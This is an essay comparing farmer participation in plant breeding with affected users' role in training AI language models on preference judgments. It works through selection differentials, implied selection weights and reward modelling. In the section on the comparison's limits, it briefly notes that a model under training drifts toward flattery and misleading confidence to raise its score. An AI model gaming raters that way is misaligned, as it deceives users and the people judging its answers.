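# Does involving affected users change what a trained system optimizes?

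## The question, and how breeding and AI training compare

Since the 1990s, some plant breeders have let farmers help decide which plants become new crop varieties, a decision that professionals at research stations otherwise make alone. Training an AI language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, involves a similar decision. The developer rewards some of the model's answers over others, and someone has to judge which answers deserve it. The judges are usually the company's staff, hired raters, or another AI model, but some developers and researchers have also tried asking affected users, meaning the people who use a system or live with its results. In both fields, it is easy to show that people took part but much harder to show that they changed the product.

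India's first high-protein-quality maize is an undisputed case of a breeding program releasing the wrong product. In the 1970s the national maize program released three varieties with unusually nutritious protein. They carried a mutation, opaque-2, that raises the grain's content of lysine and tryptophan, two amino acids that ordinary maize is short of. The protein was better, but farmers did not want the varieties. The mutation also made the kernels soft and chalky, lowered the yield and left the crop more open to insects and disease. *Maize Protein Quality and Its Improvement*, a review of the crop's history in India, attributes their unpopularity to the soft kernel and the problems that came with it. Breeders began working on hard-kernelled versions as early as 1971, checking throughout that the protein stayed good, and India has since released a series of them.

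Suppose the program had involved farmers before releasing the maize. They might have tried storing and milling the grain, then told the breeders to select for hardness as well as protein. The breeders would then have kept different plants and released a different maize. Or the farmers might have sat through some meetings, heard why lysine matters for children, felt that the program took them seriously, and planted the same soft maize they would otherwise have refused.

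If involving farmers led a breeding program to produce harder kernels, its objective would have changed, where the objective is whatever a selection process actually rewards, regardless of its written goal. If farmers instead planted the same soft maize more willingly, the change would be in legitimacy, which means that people accept a decision because of how it was reached, apart from what was decided. Both could happen at once. Farmers who got hard kernels into the program might also trust the result more because they helped shape it, and the area sown would then increase for two reasons that a count of fields couldn't separate. Anyone funding the exercise should still care which it was, because greater legitimacy alone would leave farmers harvesting soft maize.

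People who run such programs have sought both kinds of benefit. Weltzien, Smith and colleagues (2003) reviewed 48 projects in *Technical and Institutional Issues in Participatory Plant Breeding*. They distinguish "functional" participation, which aims at a better product, from "empowering" participation, which aims to give farmers skills and control. Ceccarelli (2015), in *Efficiency of Plant Breeding*, acknowledges the humanitarian and egalitarian motives but argues that breeders should work with farmers simply because it makes breeding more efficient. These reasons for involving farmers don't show what their involvement changed. Most of the programs that Weltzien and colleagues reviewed had implicitly kept conventional breeding's goal of higher production.

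### How a breeding program works

Breeding runs in cycles. Breeders first set objectives, then create variation, mostly by crossing parents that differ. They select and test among the descendants and release those that pass, which farmers may or may not adopt. The last step is checking whether the program met its objectives. *In pursuit of a better world* (Kholová, Urban and colleagues, 2021), a review of international crop breeding, describes programs that produce tens of thousands of new genotypes (genetically distinct plants) and keep only a few. It reports that getting from the decision to start breeding to a widely grown variety rarely takes less than ten years.

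Tef, the main cereal of Ethiopia, is a good example because its breeders had to revise their goal. EthioSeed's *Crop Variety Details for Tef*, an entry in the country's seed register, lists a variety named Dukem, released in 1995 and bred for yield. It did yield well, and *Significance and prospects of an orphan crop tef* (Chanyalew, Ferede and colleagues, 2019) counts it among the most adopted varieties. But its seed is a pale white, and *Quncho* (Assefa, Aliye and colleagues) reports that the color limited its appeal to farmers. Another variety, Magna, was popular for its very white seed but yielded only 1.6 to 1.8 tonnes per hectare. So in 2000 the breeders crossed the two, then carried single seeds forward each generation until each line bred true. Candidate lines of tef then go through an observation nursery, preliminary and national yield trials, and a final verification trial before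 a national release committee. One line from this cross was released in 2006 as Quncho.

Breeders have exact terms for what happens at the selection step. A trait is any measurable property of a plant, such as yield, earliness or seed color. The selector is whoever decides which plants to keep. The selection differential, S, is the average of a trait among the kept plants minus its average in the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences, as opposed to, say, a wet corner of the field. Ceccarelli gives the standard relation:

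R = h² × S

Here R, the response to selection, is the change in the trait's average in the next generation. If a population averages 1.5 tonnes per hectare, the kept plants average 1.9 and heritability is 0.5, then S is 0.4 and the next generation should average about 1.7. If heritability is zero, even very strict selection won't change the average. Kholová and colleagues point out that every trait a program adds to its list will, other things being equal, slow progress on the rest, so breeders who start selecting for seed color should expect slower progress on other traits, perhaps yield.

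Farmers can take part in any of these steps. They can help set the goal, contribute or choose parent plants, select among plants that still vary genetically, or test finished lines on their own land. When they choose only among finished or nearly finished varieties, breeders call this participatory varietal selection. The term participatory plant breeding is best kept for projects in which farmers also help set goals, or select while the variety is still taking shape. Weltzien and colleagues found that farmers mostly took part near the end of the process, testing varieties whose genetics no longer changed. A fair number of projects consulted them on breeding priorities, but very few involved them in making crosses. Their role was overwhelmingly consultative, with breeders making the decisions. After a variety is released, farmers can also influence the outcome without being invited, by choosing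 not to plant it.

### How developers train a language model on people's judgments

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, so they train it further. Methods differ, and companies publish little detail about their newest models, but a basic version goes like this.

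Somebody writes a specification, also called a constitution or model spec, that describes how the system should behave. It might include instructions to admit uncertainty or turn down certain requests. Raters then look at a question with two answers and mark the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons make up the preference data. An AI model can also do the marking, using the specification as its instructions.

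From the comparisons developers build a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single score, r. The usual method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. If answer A leads by one point, raters prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for who the rater was. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a brisk answer and 40 prefer a warm one, the brisk answer scores about 0.4 points higher, and every later step treats it as the better answer. Any rule that turns many people's conflicting judgments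 into one training signal is an aggregation rule, and this method contains one even if nobody deliberately chose it.

The next stage is optimization. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When a computer can check the result directly, such as by running tests on code, that check can supply the reward instead. In the last stage, evaluation, developers run the model through test questions and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, then decide whether to release it.

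Affected users could help write the specification or vote on it, supply the comparisons, react to answers while using the product, or take part in testing before release. Hiring raters from a wider range of backgrounds is not quite the same, because hired raters tend to put what they think the client expects ahead of their own views, according to research on annotation work cited in Peter and Devlin's *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025). Peter and Devlin also reviewed five projects that collected judgments from the public or from under-represented communities, and placed all five at the consultative end, meaning that people gave input but had no power over the final model. Weltzien and colleagues had reported much the same of farmers two decades earlier.

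### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Plant breeding | AI training |
|---|---|
| Plants in a trial | Candidate answers to a question |
| Traits, such as yield or seed color | Properties of an answer, such as length or warmth |
| Research station | Laboratory rating task |
| Farmer's field | Real use |

Breeders have often struggled to develop varieties on research stations that also do well in farmers' fields. *Breeding Better Barley — Together*, a case study from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), describes barley programs in North Africa and the Middle East whose well-managed stations tended to produce varieties that beat the local ones only under favorable conditions. The target environment, meaning the conditions in which people will use the product, was dry land with few inputs. The breeders also often selected for grain yield alone, while farmers,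 who feed barley to sheep and goats, wanted forage and straw that the animals would eat as well. The conditions in which people rate AI answers can differ just as much from those in which people use them. The rater typically judges an answer to someone else's question, spends a few minutes on it, and never has to act on it. Only evidence can show whether this distorts raters' judgment as badly as good soil and water distort breeders' judgment.

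The comparison also has limits, some of them serious. A language model in training moves toward anything that raises its score, including flattery and a confident tone that misleads the rater. Selecting barley on looks will produce good-looking plants, but the plants don't adjust to whoever is judging them, so people's liking an answer is weaker evidence of its quality than their liking a plant. Farmers can also refuse the seed and keep sowing what they have, whereas someone whose bank has replaced its help desk with a chatbot may have no such option. Breeders are limited to the genetic variation they can find or create, and Kholová and colleagues note that a trait with no variation drops off the list. A farmer's wish can therefore come to nothing even when the breeder listened carefully, while developers can write sample answers of nearly any kind they want. Finally, one AI model commonly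 serves many groups at once, whereas breeders can release one variety for dry hills and another for wet valleys, though they do feel a pull toward varieties that grow everywhere. In a 2022 paper that Peter and Devlin quote, OpenAI's researchers conceded that no single system could match everyone's preferences and that theirs followed "a specific human reference group for a specific application".

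### What would count as a difference

In both fields, the test is whether the rules, the data, the behavior or the results differ from what they would have been without the affected users. The rules are the written goals, such as a list of breeding objectives or a model's specification. The data are the recorded choices, such as which plants the selectors kept or which answers the raters preferred. Behavior is what the trained model does or, in breeding, the traits of the finished variety. Results are the effects on people, such as a bigger harvest or a correct answer to a question about a tax form.

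A change in one of these places need not reach the next. A public panel can add a sentence to a specification without affecting the ratings. New raters may choose just as the old ones did, or their different choices may be lost in the average. A model can become warmer without making anyone better off. Choices can also change while the written goal stays the same, as when farmers pick quite different plants from the breeders. Because the objective is what the process actually rewards, the wording of the rules is the weakest evidence about it, and a difference in behavior that can be traced to different choices is much stronger evidence.

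Direct comparisons between participatory and conventional breeding programs are often missing. Weltzien and colleagues found little data linking the way farmers took part to the results, and called for such comparisons. Without them, a plausible story can credit participation with a result it didn't cause, as the tef variety Quncho shows. *Participatory variety selection in the Ethiopian cereal tef (Eragrostis tef)* (Belay, Tefera and colleagues, 2006) describes trials from 2003 and 2004 in which farmers in two districts chose among improved varieties. Seed color overrode every other criterion, and the farmers overwhelmingly picked white-seeded Magna, with the market in mind. The trials can't have made color a goal for Quncho, which also has white seed, because the breeders had made its cross in 2000 with seed quality as one of their aims. They had presumably learned from Magna's popularity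 that farmers wanted white seed.

Farmers may still have made a difference later, when their selections counted in the choice among candidate lines. The line that became Quncho was not the highest yielder. The breeders alone might have released the top yielder, or they might have chosen the same line anyway because they had set out to get white seed. To find out, we would need to know what the breeders would have kept from the same plants without the farmers.

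## Measuring what a selector favored

The direct way to find out what breeders would have kept without the farmers is to have both groups select separately from the same plants, then measure what each kept. The kept plants are a better record of what a selector favored than the selector's stated reasons, though asking for reasons would be quicker. Someone walking through a field takes in many traits at once, may be able to name only a few, and may name those that sound most sensible. It takes some arithmetic to work out from the kept plants which traits each group favored.

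### How far a selector moved each trait

Suppose the onions in a field average 100 grams and a farmer keeps bulbs that average 120. The selection differential, S, is then 20 grams. The farmer's plants also ripened four days before the field as a whole, so S for ripening date is −4 days. Which trait did the farmer push harder? Grams and days have no common unit, so breeders divide each differential by the trait's standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the plants spread around their average:

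standardized S = S / σ

If σ is 20 grams for weight and 2 days for ripening, the standardized differentials are 1.0 and −2.0, so the farmer moved ripening twice as far as weight.

The maximum for this number depends on how strict the selection is. In *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, lecture notes on quantitative genetics, Walsh (2016) calculates that keeping the top 5% of plants on one normally distributed trait gives a standardized differential of about 2.06. So if our farmer kept 5% of the onions and reached only 1.0 on weight, either weight wasn't the only consideration or the farmer judged it poorly.

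S measures what the farmer favored, and the response, R = h²S, is the resulting change in the next generation. With a heritability (h²) of 0.3, the farmer's S of 20 grams would produce a response of 6 grams. Walsh cautions that the equation strictly holds for a single generation, and only if growing conditions stay the same. To find out whether the onion changed, the farmer would have to grow the offspring and measure R.

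### Traits that move together

A standardized differential still doesn't show why a trait moved. If large onions tend to grow on plants with long leaves, anyone who picks large onions will end up with long leaves too, even if they never considered leaf length. Such correlations are common. As Walsh explains, the same genes may affect both traits, or both may respond to the same patch of soil.

Breeders can correct for this by working backwards from the choices. They assume that the selector in effect gives every plant a score, multiplying each trait by some weight and adding up the results, and keeps the plants that score highest. Nobody needs to have done this consciously. Call the weights b. If bulb size and leaf length are both standardized and have a correlation of 0.5, each differential is made up of a direct part and a part that comes through the other trait:

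S(size) = b(size) + 0.5 × b(leaf)

S(leaf) = 0.5 × b(size) + b(leaf)

Now suppose the kept plants show S = 1.0 for size and 0.5 for leaf length. The only weights that fit are 1 for size and 0 for leaf length, so leaf length moved by half a standard deviation even though the selector didn't favor it.

With more traits, breeders write the same thing in matrix form:

b = P⁻¹S

Here S is the list of differentials and P is a table of the traits' variances and covariances, meaning how much each trait varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, P⁻¹, undoes the mixing. For the two onion traits, P has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and its inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere, so:

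b(size) = 4/3 × 1.0 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 1

b(leaf) = −2/3 × 1.0 + 4/3 × 0.5 = 0

Keeping S for size at 1.0 and changing only S for leaf length gives quite different selectors:

| S for size | S for leaf length | Weight on size | Weight on leaf length | What the selector favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | Large bulbs only |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Large bulbs and long leaves equally |
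| 1.0 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 | Large bulbs on short-leaved plants |

The bottom row is easy to misread. Leaf length didn't move at all, which looks like indifference. But large bulbs should have brought long leaves with them, so the selector must have been turning long-leaved plants down. (Only the ratios between weights matter here, since stricter selection makes all of them larger.)

The method has worked reasonably well on real breeders' choices. *Retrospective index weights used in multiple trait selection in a maize breeding program* (1991) calculated the weights a breeding team had implicitly used when choosing maize lines by judgment from 17 populations. Yield was the most important trait. The other traits were faults, such as wet grain and stalks that fall over, and had negative weights, as they should. When the researchers applied the weights to separate data, 78% of the lines the breeders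 had selected were also among the highest scoring. Here too, raw weights can be misleading because they depend on units. In one set of populations, barrenness (plants without ears) had a raw weight about ten times that of grain moisture, but moisture ranked as more important once the traits were on a common scale.

Covarrubias-Pazaran did the same calculation at CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research center, in *Bringing a selection index into the CIMMYT-Maize programs*. The implied weight slightly favored later flowering, even though the lines that a breeder there had kept flowered 0.39 days earlier than average. Early lines in that population also tended to yield more, so by selecting hard for yield, the breeder ended up with earlier lines.

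That example also shows where the method fails. When Covarrubias-Pazaran used the implied weights to pick lines, most of the crosses were the same as the breeder's, but the picked lines flowered 0.53 days *later* than average. This is probably because the breeder kept lines whose flowering date fell within a set margin of the best comparison variety's. A weight can favor more or less of a trait, but it can't favor staying close to a particular value. The method also can't assign a weight to a trait that nobody measured. If the selector cared about such a trait, the method will attribute its influence to whichever measured traits vary with it.

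### Two farmers, a breeder and three onion populations

*Participatory plant breeding*, by Tiemens-Hulscher, Lammerts van Bueren and colleagues, describes a Dutch experiment in which two organic onion farmers and one conventional breeder selected independently from the same material in 2004 and 2005. The researchers suspected that organic farmers, who see their crop every day and can't spray it with synthetic pesticides, have a broader idea of plant health than conventional breeders do. All three selectors had the same written goal, an onion suited to organic farming that would keep in storage without chemicals to stop it sprouting, so any difference in objective would have to show up in their choices.

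They worked under organic conditions with three populations. Two, the Round Rijnsburger Group and the Yellow Flat Rijnsburger Group, came from mixed gene bank material, and the third was an existing variety, Balstora. Each population started from 10,000 seeds. The researchers scored 30 random plants from the original population, mostly on scales from 1 to 9, and then 30 random plants or bulbs from each selection. One farmer and the breeder selected from all three populations in both years. The other farmer selected only from the Round Rijnsburger Group, in 2004.

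These are the average scores in that group, before and after selection:

| Trait | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Breeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb size (5 = medium, 7 = large) | 5.3 → 6.5 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 5.4 → 4.9 |
| Bulb shape (4 = round) | 5.0 → 4.3 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 5.3 → 4.7 |
| Hardness (higher = harder) | 6.7 → 7.5 | 7.8 → 8.0 | 7.0 → 7.6 |
| Skin firmness (higher = firmer) | 6.8 → 7.1 | 7.2 → 7.3 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

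Everyone wanted rounder, harder bulbs, because the market demands round onions and hard ones store better. But the first farmer's bulbs got larger while the breeder's got smaller, and the same happened in the other two populations. In Balstora, the farmer's average bulb size rose from 4.3 to 6.1, while the breeder's fell from 5.0 to 4.7.

The breeder probably didn't want small onions. Tiemens-Hulscher and colleagues attribute the smaller bulbs to the higher priority the breeder gave to shape and storability, while the farmers believed that large bulbs meant a higher yield. If the roundest and hardest onions in the store tended to be small, a breeder who never thought about size would still have ended up with small ones. The researchers could have tested this by calculating implied weights, but they calculated only differentials. The experiment therefore shows that the farmers and the breeder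 kept onions of different sizes, but not whether the breeder wanted to avoid large onions or just didn't insist on them.

The researchers calculated a standardized differential only where the difference from the original population was statistically significant, and then averaged those. For traits that rarely passed the test, the published average therefore overstates what the selectors usually did. The farmers' 1.15 for the number of dry skins, for example, rests on just two of their seven selections. The averages also leave out direction. The breeder's 0.51 for bulb size was a move toward smaller bulbs, but it can be misread as a weaker version of the farmers' 1.16.

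Even the starting scores differ between selectors. The original Balstora population scored 3.7 for shape in the first farmer's records and 5.1 in the breeder's. Samples of 30 are small, and growing or storage conditions may also have differed. It is therefore safest to compare each selector's onions with the starting scores in that selector's own records.

### What the breeder never saw

The farmers and the breeder differed most in when they selected. The farmers walked the field during the growing season, marked individual plants and harvested them separately. The breeder chose only among bulbs that had come out of storage.

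In the field, the farmers selected above all for earliness. All seven of their selections were significantly earlier than the original populations, with an average standardized differential of 1.99, the highest for any trait in the experiment. Both farmers said they were looking for early, healthy and vigorous plants. The plants they marked also tended to have longer leaves, more leaves, longer necks and a more upright habit, none of which they had listed. Some of these traits may just accompany vigor in onion plants, which is the correlated-trait problem again.

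Most of the farmers' selections had more downy mildew, a leaf disease that can destroy an onion crop, than the populations they came from. Tiemens-Hulscher and colleagues weren't surprised, because plants that mature early are more susceptible to it. Maturing early can still be a sensible defense, since an early onion may reach a decent size before the mildew kills its leaves.

A trait can get worse even when a selector is trying to improve it, so the farmers who talked about health may have selected for it as well as for earliness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that earliness and mildew resistance have a correlation of −0.5, and that the marked plants are 2.0 standard deviations earlier and 0.5 less resistant than the population. The implied weights are then 2.33 on earliness and 0.67 on resistance, both positive. Selecting for earliness alone would have lowered resistance by a full standard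 deviation, and the farmers would have avoided half of that loss by choosing the healthier plants among the early ones. We don't know whether the real farmers did this.

The breeder had no comparable chance to favor early plants. By spring, a bulb in a warehouse has no leaves to inspect, and its ripening date is long past. The only remaining clue to earliness was the neck, since plants with thin necks fall over and ripen sooner, and the breeder did select for thin necks. According to Tiemens-Hulscher and colleagues, earliness mattered to the breeder as well as to the farmers, so the breeder's lack of field selection is poor evidence that their preferences differed. Selectors can favor only what they can see, and this experiment changed both who was selecting and what they could see.

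If the farmers contributed a preference that breeders don't share, a seed company would need to keep involving them, or at least consulting them. If they mostly contributed the habit of looking at plants in the field, the company could send its own breeder out in July. Something like this seems to have happened. bioKennis' *Biologisch Uitgangsmateriaal & Plantaardige Veredeling* (2008), a collection of Dutch research posters on organic seed and breeding, reports that working with the farmers taught conventional breeders the value of field selection, because earliness and neck length are easiest to judge there.

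### The missing response

Three people took part, and one of the farmers selected only once. This is enough to show that these selectors chose differently, but not how organic farmers in general differ from breeders. When the experiment was first published, the researchers had not yet grown the offspring, so they had not established that the farmers' choices would produce a different onion.

Earliness may change less than 1.99 suggests, because the plants that the farmers marked in the field supplied only about a tenth of the bulbs in their final selections. They chose the rest after storage, as the breeder did. If those other bulbs came from plants of average earliness, the whole selection was only about 0.2 standard deviations earlier than average. If heritability were, say, 0.5, the next generation would be 0.1 standard deviations earlier, which would be hard to detect in a field trial.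 The true figure could be higher, because both farmers also favored thin necks.

To resolve this, the researchers planned to sow all the selections next to the original populations on two organic farms in 2006 and 2007. They expected the clearest response in earliness. Lammerts van Bueren's 2008 slides, *Examples of breeding research for organic farming in the Netherlands*, describe the trial's design, which also included onions that the breeder had selected on conventionally farmed land. The onion results in the slides concern root growth and compare organic with conventional selection. The bioKennis poster makes the same comparison and reports no difference in field or bulb traits after one generation. *Effect van selectie onder biologische en gangbare omstandigheden bij ui* (Lammerts van Bueren, Nuijten and Tiemens-Hulscher, 2012) also examines where selection should take place rather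 than who should do it. Neither the slides nor the poster compares the offspring of the farmers' selections with those of the breeder's, and the onion experiment has a measured S but no published R yet.

### Running the calculation on a model's answers

The same arithmetic would work on preference data. To learn whether affected users and hired raters favor different things, a developer could start by showing both groups the same questions, with the same four candidate answers to each, and asking everyone to pick the best. Separate scorers, who don't know which answers were picked, would then measure the traits of every answer. Length is easy to count, but scoring warmth or factual accuracy would need a careful guide or an expert.

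For each group, S contains each trait's average among the chosen answers minus its average among all the answers on offer. The developer should take this difference within each question before averaging, because a question about tax law will get longer answers than one about the capital of France, whatever the raters prefer. The variances and covariances in P should also come from differences among answers to the same question. Then b = P⁻¹S gives one set of weights per group.

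Here is an invented case with two standardized traits, length and warmth, that have a correlation of 0.5 because the warmer answers are usually longer:

| Group | S for length | S for warmth | Weight on length | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Affected users | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The hired raters and the users both favored longer answers, by exactly the same amount. The raters were selecting for length, which also brought some warmth, whereas the users chose longer answers because they were selecting for warmth. A developer who measured only length would miss this difference and report that the two groups agreed.

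With real data, the developer should check how much the weights shift when different raters or questions are used, and whether the weights predict choices that weren't used to calculate them, as the maize researchers did. Traits that almost always occur together will produce unstable weights, so the developer should include some answers that separate them, such as short warm ones and long cold ones. Raters will also prefer a middle value for some traits, as with flowering date in the CIMMYT program. If they like answers of about 200 words, a single weight on length can come out near zero even though they care about length a great deal.

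The information raters have matters as much here as it did in the onion warehouse. A rater who doesn't know tax law can reward an answer for looking correct but can't tell whether it is. Someone who files the form may find out weeks later, after the rating task is over. A low weight on accuracy might mean that the raters didn't care about it or that they couldn't judge it, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. One way to check is to give some of the raters the missing information, such as a verified answer, and see whether their weights change.

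All of this measures S. To measure R, the developer would train one copy of the model on each group's choices, with everything else the same, and compare the traits of their answers to new questions. A heritability figure can't replace that step. Heritability can't exceed 1, so the expected R in a single generation of breeding is at most as large as S, but a language model has no such limit. If the reward model has learned that warmth scores well, continued training can make the answers warmer than any that the raters saw.

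## Separating who chooses from where the choosing is done

In the onion experiment, the farmers and the breeder looked at the crop at different times, so nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the people. Most claims for farmer participation have a similar weakness. Typically a breeder selects on a research station, farmers select in their own fields, and someone compares the two sets of plants. Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues (2001), in *Farmer participation in barley breeding in Syria, Morocco and Tunisia*, report substantial differences from just such a comparison. But it changes the selector and the place at once, and either could be responsible. (A developer who replaces hired raters with users, and also moves the rating from a test page into real conversations, has the same problem.)

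If the problem is where selection is done, a breeder could rent land in the dry hills and select there without farmers. In *Decentralized-Participatory Plant Breeding*, Ceccarelli accepts that this may often be the remedy. He writes that breeding has served small farmers on poor land badly, often because breeders selected in the wrong environment, which is a different problem from leaving farmers out.

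In practice, changing who selects and changing where selection happens tend to go together. Dawson, Murphy and Jones (2007), in *Decentralized selection and participatory approaches in plant breeding for low-input systems*, point out that a breeding program can't give every location the resources of a central station, and that farmers' help makes selection in many places feasible. Participation could then improve a crop because selection happens in farmers' fields, even if their judgment adds nothing.

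### What it costs to select somewhere else

Selection is direct when breeders do it in the target environment. It is indirect when they select elsewhere, usually on a station, and rely on the gains carrying over. Ceccarelli, in *Selection methods*, credits the geneticist D. S. Falconer with showing that direct selection is almost always more efficient. The comparison comes down to one formula:

CR/R = r × (h_s / h_t)

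R is the response in the field when breeders select in the field. CR, the correlated response, is the response in the field when they select on the station. The genetic correlation, r, measures how far the genes that raise yield on the station also raise it in the field. h_s and h_t are the square roots of heritability on the station and in the target environment.

The formula follows from R = h²S. If the selector moves a trait by i standard deviations, the next generation's genetic merit moves by i × h genetic standard deviations. Selecting in the field therefore improves field yield by i × h_t. Selecting on the station improves station yield by i × h_s, and only the fraction r of that carries over to the field. Dividing one field gain by the other cancels i if selection is equally strict in both places.

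Suppose r = 0.4, h_s = 0.7 and h_t = 0.5. The station has the higher heritability, perhaps because its even soil makes genetic differences easier to see. The ratio is 0.4 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.56, so selecting on the station yields 56% of the gain from selecting in the field. For the station to yield the larger gain, r would have to be above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If the station had room for many more plants, breeders could make up some of the loss by selecting more strictly. But if r is negative, the lines that do best on the station tend to do badly in the field, and stricter selection makes the field results worse.

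How much the selection site matters therefore depends on how much the sites differ. Ceccarelli acknowledges that several scientists dispute the advantage of selecting in the target environment, but answers that most of them compared sites with similar yields. In one Canadian barley study, the best site yielded only 1.8 times as much as the worst, and the researchers found no lines changing rank between sites. Average yields on the Syrian farms in Ceccarelli's own work ranged from under 300 to nearly 3,700 kilograms per hectare.

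Some of the more dramatic figures should be interpreted carefully. Dawson and colleagues cite a calculation that direct selection was 28 times as effective in a Syrian-based barley program. The calculation compared local plants under farmers' conditions with introduced plants in a high-yielding environment, so it doesn't isolate the effect of where selection was done.

The formula works the same way whoever does the selecting. A new selector can change the outcome by favoring different traits, by being more or less strict, or by judging a trait more accurately. Testing whether farmers do any of this requires farmers and breeders to select in the same places.

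### Barley in Syria: both selectors in both places

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) ran that experiment in Syria in 1997. *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding I. Selection phase* (Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues, 2000) describes how the researchers planted 208 barley entries on two research stations and nine farms. Some entries were fixed lines and others still varied genetically. A breeder selected by eye at all eleven locations, while each host farmer selected on their own field and on both stations. The farmers managed the crop on their own land as they saw fit, except for the planting.

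The farmers were much stricter. In their own fields they kept about a tenth as many entries as the breeder did, and on the stations about half as many. But the farmers and the breeder looked for much the same traits, most often large kernels, high yields of grain and total plant matter, and tall plants, especially where the crop was under stress.

Ceccarelli later published the share of each group's selections that turned out to be high-yielding:

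| Selector | On the stations | In farmers' fields |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Farmers | 11.3% | 33.3% |

Moving from the station to the field raised the breeder's share by 8.1 percentage points and the farmers' by 22.0, an average of about 15. Replacing the breeder with farmers added 2.2 points on the stations, which was not statistically significant, and 16.1 points in the fields, an average of about 9. Where the selection was done therefore mattered more than who did it. The two changes together also had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, which would have brought farmers in their own fields to 19.4% instead of 33.3%.

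The farmers did less well in a similar comparison with lentils in Yemen. In the fields, 32.8% of their selections were high-yielding, compared with 26.6% of the breeder's, but the difference wasn't significant. On the station, the breeder did slightly better.

The Syrian farmers' lead in the fields may also be partly due to their selecting fewer entries. Suppose 20 of the 208 entries are high-yielding. A skilled selector who keeps only 10 might get 8 right, or 80%. If the same person keeps 100, the share can't exceed 20%, because there are only 20 good entries to find. The breeder kept about ten times as many entries in the fields as the farmers did, so some of the gap would have appeared even if both had judged the plants equally well. Selecting fewer entries can be useful, but a breeder can do that without farmers' help.

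Plant height shows more directly what the place did to people's choices. These are the average heights, in centimeters, of the entries that a farmer and the breeder selected on a station with favorable conditions and in a field in a dry area:

| Plants | Research station | Dry field |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 77.5 | 39.6 |
| Farmer's selections | 71.1 | 45.1 |
| Breeder's selections | 71.8 | 42.8 |

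The breeder and the farmer both chose shorter plants than average on the station and taller ones in the dry field, where the farmer's selection differential for height was larger (+5.5 centimeters against the breeder's +3.2). The switch makes practical sense because tall plants tend to fall over where barley grows well, while in a drought a short plant may be too low for a combine harvester. Anyone who had watched the farmer only on the station would have concluded that farmers in dry areas want short barley.

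Whether traditional or modern barley survived also depended on where the selection was done. About half of the original entries came from landraces (traditional local varieties), and the rest were modern lines. Breeders selecting on a station eliminated the landraces in two cycles. According to Ceccarelli, farmer selection did the same in a field with similar, fairly wet conditions, but in a dry field the modern lines disappeared.

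The 1997 selections were based on a single season, with one plot of each entry at each location, so a patch of good soil could have made a poor line look good. The researchers therefore grew the selected entries again in 1998. Ceccarelli, Grando and colleagues report in *A methodological study on participatory barley breeding II. Response to selection* that the response depended more on where the selection was done than on who did it. The breeder's and the farmers' selections differed in several traits but seldom in grain yield. When yields did differ significantly, the breeder's selections did better on the research station and the farmers' did better in farmers' fields.

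How well people select may depend more on the climate than on whether the land is theirs. *Decentralized Participatory Plant Breeding*, Ceccarelli and Grando's short summary of the Syrian program, reports that the breeder selected better than the farmers on the high-rainfall station but worse on the low-rainfall one. Neither station belonged to the farmers, so their advantage on the drier one seems to have come from their skill at judging barley under drought.

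Results from Morocco, also in Ceccarelli's review, suggest that this advantage isn't universal. Farmers and a breeder selected from the same 30 barley lines in four farmers' fields. Depending on the field, 20% to 33% of the farmers' selections had high grain yields, compared with 17% to 31% of the breeder's.

### Maize in Portugal: the same valley, different methods

In a much longer experiment in Portugal's Sousa Valley, a breeder and a farmer both selected maize on the farm. The breeder, Silas Pêgo, started the project in 1984 with local farmers and a local variety called 'Pigarro'. Mendes Moreira (2015), in *Effectiveness of Selection Methods for Improvement of Portuguese Maize (Zea mays L.)*, describes their agreement that the breeder would apply his own methods to the variety while the farmer kept selecting as usual, and that the farmer could then compare the results.

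'Pigarro' is prone to fasciation, a flattening and widening of the ear that makes room for extra rows of kernels. Over 20 cycles of the farmer's selection, the ears became shorter, wider and more fasciated, and the fitted trend for kernel rows rose from about 18 to about 23. Under the breeder's selection, ears tended to become longer and less fasciated, and the crop became more uniform. *Maize participatory breeding in Portugal* (Mendes Moreira, Satovic and colleagues, 2017) confirms that some traits moved in opposite directions. In the original analysis, published in 2008 and included in the thesis, the trends for ear length, fasciation and kernel rows were statistically significant only under the farmer's selection.

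This suggests that the farmer and the breeder may have wanted different maize. Portuguese farmers have long selected for fasciated ears, and in 1993 the Sousa Valley held a competition for the best ear. But the two also used different methods. The farmer used mass selection, choosing good plants and ears and sowing their seed. The breeder used S2 recurrent selection, which involves self-pollinating plants for two generations, testing the resulting lines and crossing the best ones. The farmer had completed 20 cycles by 2004, and the breeder had completed three by 1998.

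Any of this could have changed the ears. Someone who picks individual ears can easily favor the widest, while a breeder comparing whole inbred lines has more opportunity to favor uniformity. If the breeder had used mass selection for 20 years, his maize might have ended up looking like the farmer's. Each of them would have had to use both methods to find out.

Another population in the same project, 'Fandango', comes a little closer to separating who chooses from where. The breeder ran the first five cycles of mass selection, and a farmer later took over using the same general method. But the farmer worked in a different decade and started with plants that the breeder had already altered.

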